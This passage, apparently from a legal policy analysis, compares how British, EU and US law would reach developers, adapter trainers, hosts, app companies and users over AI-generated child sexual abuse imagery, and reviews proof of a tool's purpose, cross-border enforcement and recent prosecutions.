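Suppose a man working at home trains an adapter that makes an open image model better at generating AI CSAM of invented children. He uploads it to a hosting site under a vague name, and a company builds it into a paid app. The table shows who the main laws would cover, assuming Britain's generator offence is in force.

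| Who | Britain | EU | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Probably not, if the model is general | Unclear for weights alone, since the ban concerns AI systems | Probably not |
| Man who trained the adapter | Yes, for making, possessing and supplying it | Depends on national law | For obscene images he made or shared, but apparently not for the adapter |
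| Hosting site | Only if it knows what the file is and fails to remove it promptly | Risks liability if it knows and doesn't act | Must report abuse images it knows about, but the adapter isn't an image |
| App company | Yes, unless it had no cause to suspect what the adapter was for | Yes, under the ban | For obscene images it knowingly produces or distributes |
| App user | Yes, for making and possessing the images | Usually, though some countries may exempt private images | For producing or receiving obscene images; possession at home may be protected |

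The results change if the adapter depicts a real woman. In Britain, the app company would probably commit the nudify-tool offence, and a user who made a sexual image of her without consent would commit a separate offence. Whether the man who trained the adapter broke the law would depend on whether a reasonable person would think he made it to generate sexual images. In the United States, federal law would probably not apply until somebody published an image or threatened to.

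In all three jurisdictions, the base-model developer is the hardest of the five for these laws to reach, although its choices about training data affect everyone downstream. The laws therefore do little to make developers filter training data, test a model after fine-tuning or release it in stages.

### Proving what a tool is for

Some adapters are easy to classify. A file trained on abuse images, advertised on an abuse forum and named after a victim can hardly have any purpose other than generating abuse images. Classification is harder when someone could produce such images by combining two adapters that each have a plausible lawful use, such as one for a young actor's face and one for adult pornography. Merged models are harder still to classify because it is more difficult to tell what went into them.

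Prosecutors will usually need evidence from outside the model file, such as messages, training images or finished pictures. In *Anderegg*, the defendant had allegedly explained to the minor how he made the images. If police find abuse images on the same computer, they can often charge the suspect under older laws. The British offence should matter most when someone trains and sells generators but keeps no pictures, or deletes the pictures and keeps the model. It could reach a supplier like the person who shared models of 128 victims, if police can identify the supplier.

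A test based on whether abuse is a tool's primary purpose, like the European Parliament's, protects artists and general developers but gives offenders an incentive to build tools that do other things as well. Britain's reasonable-person test is harder to evade this way, but it is less predictable for someone who publishes a LoRA for drawing adult nudes and can't control which faces other people add.

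### Offline users and foreign sites

To enforce a ban on possession, police still need to know whose computer to search. The Crime and Policing Act lets British border officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it holds abuse material. Their scan takes about 15 seconds and detects only files already in a national database, so it would miss a newly generated image. Nothing in the factsheet indicates that the database includes models.

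Investigators learned of Anderegg because Meta reported his Instagram message. If he had kept everything on his laptop, there might have been no case. Possession laws can still deter people who fear being searched for another reason, and they let police act on a generator they find by chance. But people who share nothing are the least likely to be charged under them.

Both British tool offences apply to conduct abroad by UK nationals and companies formed in the UK. A foreign company that supplies an app to British customers might still commit part of the offence in Britain, but police would have to reach its managers. EU rules on AI apply to anyone who offers a system in the EU, but collecting a fine from an anonymous operator would be hard. The archive that supplied nearly all the models shared on the 4chan board is a more realistic target for payment companies, internet providers and courts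 in its own country than for a foreign regulator.

Britain also has a new offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for people who run or moderate online services intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. It could apply to the administrators of a dark-web forum even if they never make an image themselves. It should not apply to hosts that are only careless, because prosecutors must prove intention. This offence was also not in force in late August 2026.

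### Enforcement so far

Most known cases rely on laws about images and abuse, not tools. Hugh Nelson, who sold abuse images he had made from photographs of real children, received an 18-year sentence in Britain in 2024 for a range of child sexual abuse offences. In February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests in Operation Cumberland, a Danish-led investigation of a man who allegedly produced AI CSAM and distributed it to paying customers. A jury also convicted Seaton of possessing child pornography. Anderegg, whose arrest the Justice Department announced in 2024, still faced three charges after the August 2026 ruling.

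Companies have mostly faced regulators and civil lawsuits. In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudify site, £50,000 because the site lacked proper age checks. Ofcom was enforcing rules that keep children away from pornography, and did not fine the company for undressing adults in photographs. The larger actions over Grok were mostly unresolved in early December 2026.

The offences for tools are too new to have much of an enforcement record. Britain's nudify offence has been in force for just over five months, and police received their guidance, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only in October. The EU's ban is a few days old. An early test will be whether prosecutors use the British offence against a well-known app with many lawful users, or only against small operators who openly advertise abuse.
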